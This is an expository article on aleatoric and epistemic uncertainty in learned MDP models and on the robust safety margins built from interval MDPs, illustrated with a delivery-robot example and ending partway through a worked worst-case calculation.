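# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Learned Environment Models, and the Safety Margins Built on Them

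## Two kinds of uncertainty in an agent's model

A machine that acts over many steps, such as a mobile robot or the controller of a power plant, can choose its actions by trial and error alone, or it can plan. A planning agent uses a model of its environment to predict where each course of action leads, then takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Planning requires fewer real trials, which matters where a failed trial breaks something. But the agent then depends on its model, which engineers usually have to estimate from limited data.

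A plan based on a learned model can go wrong in two ways. An action may fail by chance even though the model's probabilities are right, or those probabilities may be wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is the randomness behind the first kind of failure, and it remains even if the agent knows the environment's true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is the agent's ignorance of those probabilities. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but could remove the uncertainty about the word, unlike the uncertainty about the flip, by looking it up in a dictionary.

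### The model, the policy and the value

Planning models are usually formalized as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a finite set of states $S$ with one initial state, a finite set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$ and a transition function $P$. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

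A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that chooses an action from the current state or from the whole history. Once the policy is fixed, every sequence of states has a definite probability under the model, and so the policy has a value: the expected total reward, or, where safety is the concern, the probability of reaching a goal without entering a bad state on the way. For that second kind of value the best achievable number at each state satisfies

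$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,a,s')\, V(s'),$$

with $V = 1$ at the goal and $V = 0$ wherever the goal is out of reach. A planner starts with zeros everywhere except at the goal and applies the right-hand side over and over until the numbers settle. This procedure is value iteration, and most of the robust methods in this field are modifications of it.

All of this presupposes $P$, which somebody has to supply. The simplest way is to count. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ on $N(s,a)$ occasions, and $N(s,a,s')$ of them ended in $s'$, the estimate is

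$$\hat{P}(s,a,s') = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

The model made of these fractions is called the nominal model. It is the single best estimate of the environment, with no allowance for error, so a planner that uses it treats a fraction based on five observations the same as one based on five million.

### A robot with two routes

For example, a delivery robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.85, and it can take a short route or a long one. In trials, the short route succeeded 19 times out of 20 and the long route 1,840 times out of 2,000. The MDP needs only three states (depot, goal, stranded) and two actions at the depot, so the value at the depot is the larger of the two success probabilities. In the nominal model, these are 0.95 and 0.92. Both meet the requirement, and a nominal planner chooses the short route.

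That choice rests on twenty trials. If the short route's true success rate were exactly 0.85, it would still produce 19 or more successes in 20 about one time in six. At a true rate of 0.80, which fails the requirement, it would do so about one time in fourteen, so the result does not rule out either rate. The evidence for the long route is much stronger. At a true rate of 0.85, the expected number of successes in 2,000 trials would be 1,700, and the actual 1,840 is almost nine standard deviations above that.

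More trials would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the short route. They would be of almost no use on the long route, where the robot already knows that the failure rate is about 8%. Another 20,000 trips there would make that figure slightly more precise and strand about 1,600 more parcels. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, makes the same point with a biased coin. More flips improve the estimate of the bias but don't make any individual flip less random.

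Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by how each could be measured. Internal variance is how much the total reward varies from run to run when the same policy is run many times from the same state in a fixed model. Parametric variance is how much the computed value varies when the model is estimated again from each of many fresh data sets, and it shrinks as the data sets grow. For the robot, internal variance shows up as about one stranded parcel in every twelve on the long route. Parametric variance shows up when a second batch of twenty trials on the short route gives 17 successes where the first gave 19.

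Parametric variance can matter even with large samples. Mannor and colleagues built a model with only 64 states from the records of a mail-order firm, which covered about 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. They split the data into segments and estimated the firm's future profit from each. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.1% of the value with about 1.5 million transactions per segment and 2.9% with about 16 million, a slower improvement than the square-root rule for independent samples would give. The firm could ignore the internal variance because random variation averages out over so many customers. With a robot that carries one urgent parcel, there is nothing to average over, so its operator has to consider both kinds of variance.

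Small errors also compound over a plan. If the long route has ten legs and the robot must survive all of them, it arrives with probability 0.90 at 0.99 per leg, and with probability 0.82 at 0.98 per leg. An error of one percentage point in each estimate is enough to change whether the plan meets the requirement. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives this sensitivity as a main reason not to trust point estimates, because small changes in the transition probabilities usually hurt a policy that is optimal for the estimated ones.

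### Two remedies

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty need different remedies, and neither remedy can replace the other. Gathering information reduces epistemic uncertainty. When aleatoric uncertainty makes the odds bad, the agent needs a different plan or a different environment, such as another route, better wheels or a ramp cleared of ice.

How often each kind of uncertainty applies depends on the hazards. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a mapping of the literature on safe learning agents, catalogued 178 sources of risk in 72 papers. Roughly half of the risks were purely epistemic. A hole in the floor, for example, is dangerous to a robot only until the robot finds it. The other half combined both kinds of uncertainty. If the floor around the hole is slippery, knowing where the hole is helps, but the robot will still sometimes slip in. These proportions reflect what researchers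 choose to study and don't measure how robots come to harm in practice, since 67 of the 178 risks came from abstract test problems with no real-world harm attached.

There is a respectable objection to the whole distinction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report it as a common Bayesian argument: if the agent must decide now, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant. Suppose the robot leaves in one minute, and suppose that before any trial it held every success rate to be equally likely. Averaging over what remains possible after the trials gives the short route a success probability of 0.91 and the long route 0.92. The robot takes the long route by a hair, and for that single trip it makes no difference which part of the 9% is chance and which is ignorance. (The small reversal against the nominal model comes from the starting assumption, which pulls a record of 20 trials much harder than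 a record of 2,000.)

The argument is sound, but agents are often not in that position, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman also point out. They can decline or postpone the decision, or act in order to learn something. The robot could make forty test trips on the short route with an empty tray before it carries a parcel. Such trips would be worth the time on the short route but not on the long one. The true rate must also be at least 0.85, and we can't tell from a single averaged figure of 0.91 how likely it is to be lower than that.

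An agent cannot always gather more information, though. Badings and colleagues discuss offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of historical data. Past a certain point, it cannot reduce its epistemic uncertainty any further in practice, even if more data would reduce it in principle. Such an agent, or one for which each further trial is dangerous, can only allow for what it does not know.

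### The safety margin

The methods that make such an allowance mostly share one construction. In place of the nominal model the agent keeps an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of all models it treats as possible. It then scores each policy by the worst model in the set, as though an opponent, whom the literature calls nature, were free to pick that model. The score is the policy's robust value. The safety margin is the robust value minus the level of safety required:

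$$\text{margin}(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{P} - r,$$

where $V^{\pi}_{P}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from the initial state under model $P$, and $r$ is the requirement, 0.85 for the robot. A positive margin means that the policy meets the requirement in every model the agent considers possible.

Suppose the trials are consistent with success rates as low as 0.75 on the short route and 0.90 on the long one. The actual bounds depend on the confidence level and the statistical method, which are better discussed with interval MDPs. At these lower bounds, the short route has a margin of −0.10 and the long route a margin of +0.05, which reverses the nominal model's ranking.

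Both kinds of uncertainty affect the margin, but they enter at different places. Aleatoric uncertainty is already included in every value the planner computes, while epistemic uncertainty sets the distance between the nominal value and the robust one. On the long route, chance lowers the probability from 1 to the nominal value of 0.92, and ignorance lowers it by a further 0.02 to 0.90, which exceeds the requirement by 0.05. On the short route, chance appears to lower it by only 0.05, but ignorance lowers it by another 0.20, which makes the margin negative. More data could recover at most 0.02 on the long route. On the short route, more data would narrow the set, but it might reveal either a comfortable margin or a true rate of 0.78, which is too low to meet the requirement.

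### Why a single score will not do

Many systems report their uncertainty as a single number, which is usually the sum of the two kinds. The robot's figures show why this is a problem. If a delivery counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of one trip's outcome is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Dividing that variance by the number of trials gives the variance of the estimate.

| Route | Trials | Successes | Estimated rate | Variance of one trip | Variance of the estimate |
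|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.0024 |
| Long | 2,000 | 1,840 | 0.92 | 0.074 | 0.00004 |

The sum of the two variances is the expected squared error when the robot predicts its next trip, which is 0.050 for the short route and 0.074 for the long one. By this score the long route is more uncertain, so a robot told to gather data wherever the score is highest would run trial 2,001 on the route it knows almost perfectly. The earlier equal-odds starting assumption changes the totals to 0.083 and 0.074, which reverses the order. This doesn't make the score more useful, because the two totals differ by about a tenth, while the part due to ignorance is nearly a hundred times larger on the short route.

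The textbook case of a learning agent mistaking noise for something it can learn is the "noisy TV". To make an agent explore, designers often reward it for visiting situations that its model predicts badly. If the environment contains a screen full of static, the agent stays in front of it, because the prediction error there never falls. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, attribute the failure to the raw error, which mixes a part that learning can remove with a part that it cannot. They train a second network to predict how much error will remain on each transition once learning has finished, and reward only the error above that floor. On a small grid world with both learnable and random transitions, this produced a more accurate model, and sooner, than raw error or visit counts did. The learned floor also includes errors that remain only because the model's network has limited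 capacity. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an advantage for exploration, since it steers the agent towards what its model can still learn in practice. It would be a drawback for a safety margin, because those errors are still epistemic. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the model's improvement instead of its error. They describe telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart as extremely challenging, and robust exploration in the presence of such noise as an open problem.

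Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can cause accidents as well as wasted exploration. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross a two-by-five grid beside a cliff. The path along the ledge earned 4.8 points on average, but each windy tile carried a 5% chance of a gust that knocked the agent off. The path away from the ledge earned exactly 4. Two of the agents avoided risk by marking down actions with variable outcomes, and differed only in how they measured that variability. One used the spread of outcomes its network had learned, which is also inflated where the network has seen little data. The other used an estimate that excluded the uncertainty caused by lack of data. Both ended up on the safe path, but over 30 training runs the first agent took longer to find it and fell more often while learning.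 The experiment shows that an agent that mistakes its own inexperience for danger marks down safe actions it has not tried enough, though a ten-tile grid cannot show how large the effect would be in a serious application.

During training, Clements and colleagues' agent favors actions with high epistemic uncertainty, because it can learn the most from unfamiliar actions. In operation, the same uncertainty should count against an action, as it does in the safety margin. An agent can only switch between these two uses if it estimates epistemic uncertainty separately from aleatoric uncertainty.

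This raises three questions. Should the agent represent its ignorance with an interval around each estimated probability, a bound on the disturbances in an equation of motion, or the disagreement among several neural networks? How should it plan against that ignorance without becoming so cautious that it never leaves the depot? And does a guarantee that holds for every model in the set also hold in the real environment, which may not be in the set? The robot's 2,000 trials on the long route used particular loads on a particular floor, so if it starts to carry twice the weight, its margin of 0.05 may give no protection.

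## How the two kinds are defined, and where the definitions conflict

For the delivery robot, the variance of a single trip's outcome measured chance, and the variance of the estimated success rate measured ignorance. Those formulas suit a success rate estimated from repeated trials, but researchers want definitions that cover any prediction. The three that matter most here are based on information, on how much uncertainty further data can remove, and on how many models remain plausible. All three give the same result for a coin known to be fair, where there is nothing left to learn, but their results differ for slightly harder cases, some of which matter for safety.

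### Three definitions and three coins

The definition by information starts from entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome $Y$ is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. Suppose the agent does not know which model $M$ is true but gives each candidate a probability. Its total uncertainty about the outcome then splits exactly into two terms:

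$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[H(Y \mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;M)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the true model. The epistemic term is the mutual information between model and outcome, which is how much knowing the true model would reduce the entropy on average. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) describes this split as commonly adopted but questions whether its terms are good measures.

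If the agent knows that a coin is fair, the next flip has one bit of entropy. The agent has only one candidate model and nothing left to learn about the coin, so the whole bit is aleatoric. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, heads still has a probability of one half and the total is again one bit. But somebody who knew which coin it was could predict every flip, so the whole bit is epistemic. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first situation to consulting several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to consulting several doctors whose diagnoses contradict each other.

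The formula agrees with the variances for the robot under the equal-odds starting assumption. Total uncertainty is similar for the two routes, 0.44 bits for the short one and 0.40 for the long one, but the epistemic part is 0.03 bits for the short route and about 0.0004 bits for the long one.

The definition by reducibility, which doesn't use entropy, says that epistemic uncertainty is the part more data would remove and aleatoric uncertainty is the rest. This fits both coins, because the fair coin stays unpredictable however many times it is flipped, while one flip of the trick coin shows how all later flips will land.

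Defining epistemic uncertainty by the number of plausible models gives a different answer for the trick coin. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses the same case, a belief that some probability is either 0 or 1, to show the conflict. Under axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed, epistemic uncertainty decreases as the set of plausible models shrinks, so an agent that has narrowed all possible biases down to two has almost no epistemic uncertainty left. It would have the most if it knew nothing about the bias, as with the coin in the table whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

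| What the agent knows about the coin | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Biases still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1 | 1 | 0 | One |
| It has two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | Two |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | All from 0 to 1 |

The trick coin has more than three times as much epistemic uncertainty as the unknown coin when measured by mutual information, but less when measured by the number of plausible models. Kirchhof and colleagues also describe a school of thought that equates epistemic uncertainty with distance from the training data. Under that definition, we can't say how much epistemic uncertainty the trick coin has until we know how much data the agent has seen nearby.

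A safety margin depends on the worst plausible coin, not on the mutual information or the count. If the agent bets on heads, the worst plausible coin is one that never lands heads, both for the trick coin and for the unknown one, so the margin is the same.

### How the line moves with the model

Defining the two kinds of uncertainty by reducibility leaves open what counts as more data, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note of their own definition. If two classes overlap on the only feature a learner records, more examples of the same form will never separate them. A second feature might separate them completely, removing uncertainty that looked irreducible. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and adding location explains much of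 the difference.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen generalized from such cases in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), a paper on structural engineering. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, they held that modelers choose whether to label an uncertainty epistemic or aleatoric, and use the label to show others whether they intend to reduce that uncertainty or accept it.

Adding a sensor to the robot would change the label. The long route fails on 8% of trips, which the robot's model treats as chance. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten, and the robot fails on 62% of trips on wet days and 2% on dry days, which averages to 8%. With a moisture sensor, the robot could wait for a dry day. But both rates would be unknown at first, because the robot's 2,000 old records don't include the state of the floor. The sensor would turn apparent randomness into ignorance of these two rates,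 and more trips would reduce that ignorance.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treat an uncertainty as epistemic while the agent is still gathering information about it, and as aleatoric once the agent stops. If the agent later finds something new to measure, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible relative to a chosen model from uncertainty that is irreducible because randomness is part of the underlying physical theory. Radioactive decay is the standard example of the latter, and no sensor can reduce that uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a robot will slip on a wet floor is mostly of the former type, so a model with better sensor data could reduce it.

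In practice, a model's defects can also be mistaken for noise. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve, where some error remains no matter how much data there is. One school calls this error aleatoric because nothing can reduce it as long as the model is a straight line, while another calls it epistemic because a curved model would reduce it.

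The second convention is safer for setting a safety margin. Suppose that in the robot's model the failure rate rises linearly with load, but the true rate jumps once the load passes 20 kilograms. Data from more trips will make the estimate of the line more precise, but the line will still be wrong near the jump. If the designer treats the remaining error as noise, the uncertainty set will shrink around the wrong line.

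### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot reduce

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definitions by information and by reducibility contradict each other, although both seemed to fit the coins. The reducibility definition in question comes from Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper on computer vision, which defines epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that enough data can remove.

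In Young's construction, each data point has a binary input $X$ and a binary label $Y$. At the start, a fair coin flip fixes a hidden bit $J$. At $X=0$, every label is a new fair coin flip, independent of $J$. At $X=1$, the label is always $J$. All the training data come from $X=0$, and the agent has to predict the label at $X=1$.

The training labels have the same distribution whether $J$ is 0 or 1, so the agent's belief about $J$ stays fifty-fifty however large the training set is. Its total uncertainty about the label at $X=1$ is therefore one bit, or $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in the natural-logarithm units that Young uses. $J$ determines this label, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is $\log 2$. A single observation at $X=1$ reveals $J$ and reduces the epistemic term to zero.

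All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic under the information formula, whose aleatoric term is zero. But no amount of training data reduces it, so it is aleatoric under the reducibility definition, and no classification can satisfy both definitions.

Young also calculates how much each kind of data helps when the labels at $X=1$ are noisy. If they differ from $J$ 10% of the time, the epistemic term is 0.37 and stays at that value no matter how many points are observed at $X=0$. Each observation at $X=1$ multiplies an upper bound on the term by 0.6, so ten of them bring it below 0.01. Real training sets may include a few points from the rare region. If one point in 10,000 comes from $X=1$, Young's lower bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 points.

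Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the agent can gather data. This leaves the meaning of aleatoric uncertainty unchanged but splits epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible kind, which goes away with more data from the same source, and a mechanism-reducible kind, which goes away only with data from a different source.

Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is a particular problem for an agent that avoids danger. A robot that stays off a loading ramp because it might tip over never records what happens there. In the counting formula for transition probabilities, $N(s,a)$ stays at zero for the ramp, so the formula gives no estimate. A year of safe deliveries may not reduce the robot's uncertainty about the ramp, and the only observation that would resolve it could be an accident.

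Young points out that a single epistemic score does not distinguish between a need for more data and a need for different data. For the ramp, the robot needs different data. An engineer could measure the slope, send a dummy load down it, or run the trip in a simulator known to model the friction correctly. If none of these is possible, the safety margin has to include the uncertainty permanently.

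Ordinary validation won't expose the problem. Engineers often check that a model is calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 50% happen about half the time. A model that predicts 50% at $X=1$ passes this check because $J$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Young also proves that disagreement among neural networks can miss this kind of uncertainty entirely.

More data can increase the epistemic term. In one of Young's examples, a hidden bit and an outcome are independent coin flips, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing the hidden bit would not help predict the outcome, so the uncertainty about the outcome is all aleatoric. Once the sensor has reported, the agent could work out the outcome if it knew the hidden bit, so the uncertainty is all epistemic. The agent predicts the outcome no worse than before, but it now has a reason to find out the hidden bit.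 The robot's moisture sensor had a similar effect.

Young's main construction is extreme, since nothing at $X=0$ has any bearing on $X=1$. In real environments, data from one condition usually provides some information about another. A robot that has measured how its wheels grip a gentle slope can roughly estimate how they would grip a steeper one. But that estimate relies on an assumption about how grip on the two slopes is related, which data from the gentle slope alone cannot confirm.

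### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two-way distinction should be replaced, because two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers have used them to describe. For example, researchers have used "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean the spread of the training data, the spread of the evaluation data, the average entropy under the agent's current candidate models, and the entropy that would remain after infinite data. These quantities can be equal, but they generally differ.

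They also object that the information formula only estimates what people usually want to know, which is how much uncertainty further data would remove. For the coin with an unknown bias, the formula gives 0.28 bits, but endless flips would remove nothing if the coin turned out to be fair and a whole bit if it had two heads. The 0.28 is an average over the agent's current beliefs, so it can be far from the actual reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the estimate could be poor when models had little data, even for very simple models that were guaranteed to converge on the truth eventually.

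Their alternative starts from a decision and a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad each result would be. The agent's uncertainty is the loss it expects from the action it considers best, written $h[p_n]$, where $p_n$ is its prediction after $n$ data points. If the decision is a numerical forecast and the loss is the squared error, this quantity is the variance. If the decision is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one, it is the entropy. The choice between variance and entropy thus follows from the decision. The reducible part is the fall to expect from unlimited further data:

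$$\text{reducible} = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big].$$

The average is over the data the agent could receive. Defining it requires specifying the loss function, how the agent learns, and its data-gathering policy.

The robot's loss is 1 for a failed delivery and 0 for a successful one. Under the equal-odds assumption, it prefers the long route and expects to fail on 8.04% of trips. If it can test the short route as often as it likes before choosing, it will learn that route's true success rate and switch if the rate is better. Under its present beliefs, this lowers the expected failure rate to 6.27%, so about 1.8 percentage points are reducible. If it can only make more trips on the long route, the reducible part is about 0.01 points, even though the robot starts with the same knowledge in both cases.

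This account is more exact than the information formula, but it is hard to apply. Nobody has infinite data, and the agent has to use the same model whose errors are in question to predict what a test would show. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend estimating the gain from a finite batch of data. They also warn that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that only a comparison with outside evidence is. Their measure leaves a further gap for safety margins because it averages over the agent's beliefs, and they mention worst-case decision rules only as an alternative.

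### Agents that can ask questions

Kirchhof and colleagues mainly criticize the use of the two labels for language-model agents, such as chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not mention a country. No amount of training would let the chatbot know which country the user means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't know or stops replying, the uncertainty looks aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, contain ambiguities of this kind.

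*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method by Hou and colleagues (2024) that measures how much a clarification would reduce a language model's uncertainty. Hou and colleagues called this quantity aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the question. But they also suggested reducing it by asking the user, which conflicts with the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible.

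Kirchhof and colleagues want researchers to treat an underspecified request as a separate source of uncertainty, and to study which follow-up questions are worth asking. They also want agents to explain in words what they are unsure about, instead of only giving a number. They would keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", which they still find useful for choosing training examples, but they ask anyone who uses them to say exactly what they mean.

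### Whether a relative definition is enough

One can accept most of these criticisms and still keep the distinction. For a decision, it may be enough to separate chance from ignorance relative to a stated model and a stated way of gathering data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that the available experiments can reduce. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, likewise ask engineers to be clear about their assumptions. In their example, the wind load on a building is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness also includes epistemic uncertainty.

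This reply deals with several of the cases above. The uncertainty about the trick coin is reducible if the agent can watch a flip before it bets, and irreducible if it must bet on the first flip. In Young's construction, the uncertainty is reducible if the agent may sample at $X=1$. The chatbot's uncertainty is reducible if it may ask.

Young anticipates the reply and regards it as a concession, since it gives up the claim that the two kinds differ in whether more training data reduces them. Young objects less to what researchers believe than to what they build. Some systems collect more ordinary data wherever the epistemic score is high, and some tests accept an uncertainty estimate because it shrinks as the data set grows. Both rely on the absolute definition, whether or not their designers would defend it. Young's objection seems right, and it means the reply works only if engineers state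 the model and the source of data.

Keeping aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate takes effort. In earthquake hazard analysis, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee recommended that analysts separate the two and show users the full epistemic part. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review of that method, judged that much if not most of the work in such a study would go into handling uncertainty.

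A report by PNNL, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, records the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it does not affect the insights that matter for a decision. In the wet-floor example, it does affect them. Suppose the robot has no moisture sensor, but its operator knows how often the floor is wet and how often the robot fails on it. If the operator treats wetness as chance, the long route has a value of 0.92 and a margin of +0.07 over the required 0.85. If the operator treats wetness as something the robot does not know, the robust value is calculated for the worst case, a wet floor, so it is 0.38 and the margin is −0.47. The label therefore matters to a planner that uses the worst case, but not to one that averages, which gets 0.92 either way.

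Here the facts favor one label over the other. If the floor changes from day to day, 100 trips on different days will produce about 8 failures. But if the robot works in a single building whose floor is either always wet or always dry, with a one-in-ten chance that it is wet, 100 trips will produce either about 2 failures or about 62. The expected number is still 8, but an operator who treats the floor as if it changed every day will not expect 62 failures. A stated model therefore has to include what stays the same from one trip to the next.

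Stating the model does not help with errors that the model leaves out. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that if the true environment is not among the models the agent considers, its predictions can depend on where the data came from, even after infinite data. Stating how the data will be gathered can also be difficult, since a chatbot's designer cannot list every question the chatbot might ask. This is easier for a robot that plans with a finite MDP, because its designer has already listed its states and actions, and the visit counts show which of them it has tried and how often.

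## Interval Markov decision processes, from data to policy

An interval MDP is an MDP in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. Two functions, $\underline{P}(s,a,s')$ and $\overline{P}(s,a,s')$, replace the transition function $P$, and nature may choose any probabilities for the next state that lie within the bounds and sum to one. Such a choice exists as long as

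$$\sum_{s'} \underline{P}(s,a,s') \;\le\; 1 \;\le\; \sum_{s'} \overline{P}(s,a,s').$$

If the two bounds are equal everywhere, the model is an ordinary MDP.

Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced interval MDPs under the name bounded-parameter MDPs. They intended the model partly for problems in which nobody can say how likely the different values of an unknown transition probability are. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, had already used it to shrink very large MDPs. They merged states that behave almost alike and used intervals to record how much the probabilities varied among the merged states. An interval of [0.90, 0.94] may then mean that one state has a probability of exactly 0.90 and another exactly 0.94, and no number of trials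 will narrow it. The 2024 survey by Suilen and colleagues therefore warns that an uncertainty set is not always epistemic. In a model learned from counts, though, the intervals do represent ignorance.

The coins from the previous section show how an interval separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair gets the interval [0.5, 0.5] for heads, with zero width, and a coin with an unknown bias gets [0, 1]. The probabilities describe the randomness, and the width of the interval measures our ignorance of them. The coin that has either two heads or two tails also gets [0, 1], because an interval can't leave out the values between its ends. Including those values doesn't change the worst case for a single bet.

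### From counts to intervals

Suppose the agent has taken an action $N$ times, and a fraction $\hat{P}$ of those trials ended in a particular next state. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, gives the interval

$$\hat{P} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $\gamma$ is the allowed error, meaning the greatest probability with which the interval may miss the true value. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving its width takes four times as much data.

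A plan usually depends on many transitions, and its guarantee fails if any of their intervals misses the true probability. If there are $K$ intervals and each misses with probability at most $\gamma$, the probability that at least one misses is at most $K\gamma$. An engineer who wants 95% coverage for the whole model therefore divides the remaining 5% among the intervals. The usual procedure, described in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026), divides it equally among all combinations of state, action and next state.

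The delivery robot needs only two intervals, one for each route's success rate, because the failure rate is whatever remains. Each interval has an allowed error of 0.025. The table shows the resulting lower bounds and their margins against the required 0.85, for both Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval.

| Route | Successes | Hoeffding lower bound | Margin | Clopper–Pearson lower bound | Margin |
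|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 19 of 20 | 0.62 | −0.23 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Long | 1,840 of 2,000 | 0.89 | +0.04 | 0.905 | +0.055 |

These replace the bounds of 0.75 and 0.90 assumed in the first section. Both methods still favor the long route, and the short route does not pass under either.

The Clopper–Pearson method computes its bounds from the binomial distribution of the success count. Its lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur with probability $\gamma/2$. For example, 19 or more successes in 20 trials would occur in only about one of every eighty batches if the short route's true success rate were 0.72. Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, gives the same width for an observed fraction of 0.95 as for one of 0.50, although a fraction near 0 or 1 varies much less from one batch of trials to the next.

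The difference matters for safety because the success rates in question are usually close to 1. If the short route kept succeeding on 95% of trips, the robot would need about 220 trips before the margin became positive with Hoeffding's inequality, while 76 successes in 80 trips would be enough with Clopper–Pearson. The other 140 trips are needed only because Hoeffding's bound is looser.

Dividing the allowed error among more transitions widens the intervals only slowly, because $\gamma$ appears inside a logarithm. If the two routes belonged to a model with 1,450 uncertain transitions, the allowed error per transition would be 725 times smaller, but the Hoeffding intervals would be only about 58% wider. The long route's margin would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. The robot would need about two and a half times as many trials to restore the original width.

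Schnitzer and colleagues note that an action the agent has never tried gets the interval [0, 1] for every next state. The robot has never tried the loading ramp, so the worst case these intervals allow is that it tips over every time, which gives the ramp a robust value of 0 and a margin of −0.85. A robust planner will avoid the ramp as long as another action has a better lower bound, so the interval never narrows.

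### Planning against nature

To find a robust policy, the planner adds one step to the value equation for ordinary MDPs. Before it compares actions, it lets nature choose the worst probabilities for each of them:

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\; \sum_{s' \in S} p(s')\,V(s').$$

$\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions over next states whose probabilities lie within the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. The intervals are rectangular, meaning that the error for one state-action pair does not limit the error for another, so nature's problem can be solved separately for each pair.

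The minimization looks expensive. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the number of extreme distributions, one of which is always a worst case, can grow exponentially with the number of next states. If an action has 21 possible next states, and each probability may be anywhere from half to one and a half times 1/21, there are almost four million of them. But nature doesn't have to examine them all, because sorting the next states leads straight to the worst one:

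1. Sort the next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each next state its lower bound. The probability that remains, up to a total of 1, is the budget.
3. Go down the list and raise each state to its upper bound for as long as the budget lasts. The state at which it runs out gets whatever is left, and all later states keep their lower bounds.

In this example, one action has three possible results: the robot reaches the goal (value 1), enters a state from which it can still recover (value 0.6), or hits a hazard (value 0). The lower bounds in the table below add up to 0.84, which leaves a probability of 0.16 to distribute. In the worst case, it goes to the lowest-value results first. Adding 0.07 to the hazard raises it to its upper bound of 0.08. The remaining 0.09 raises the recoverable state from 0.03 to 0.12, still below its upper bound, and the goal stays at its lower bound.

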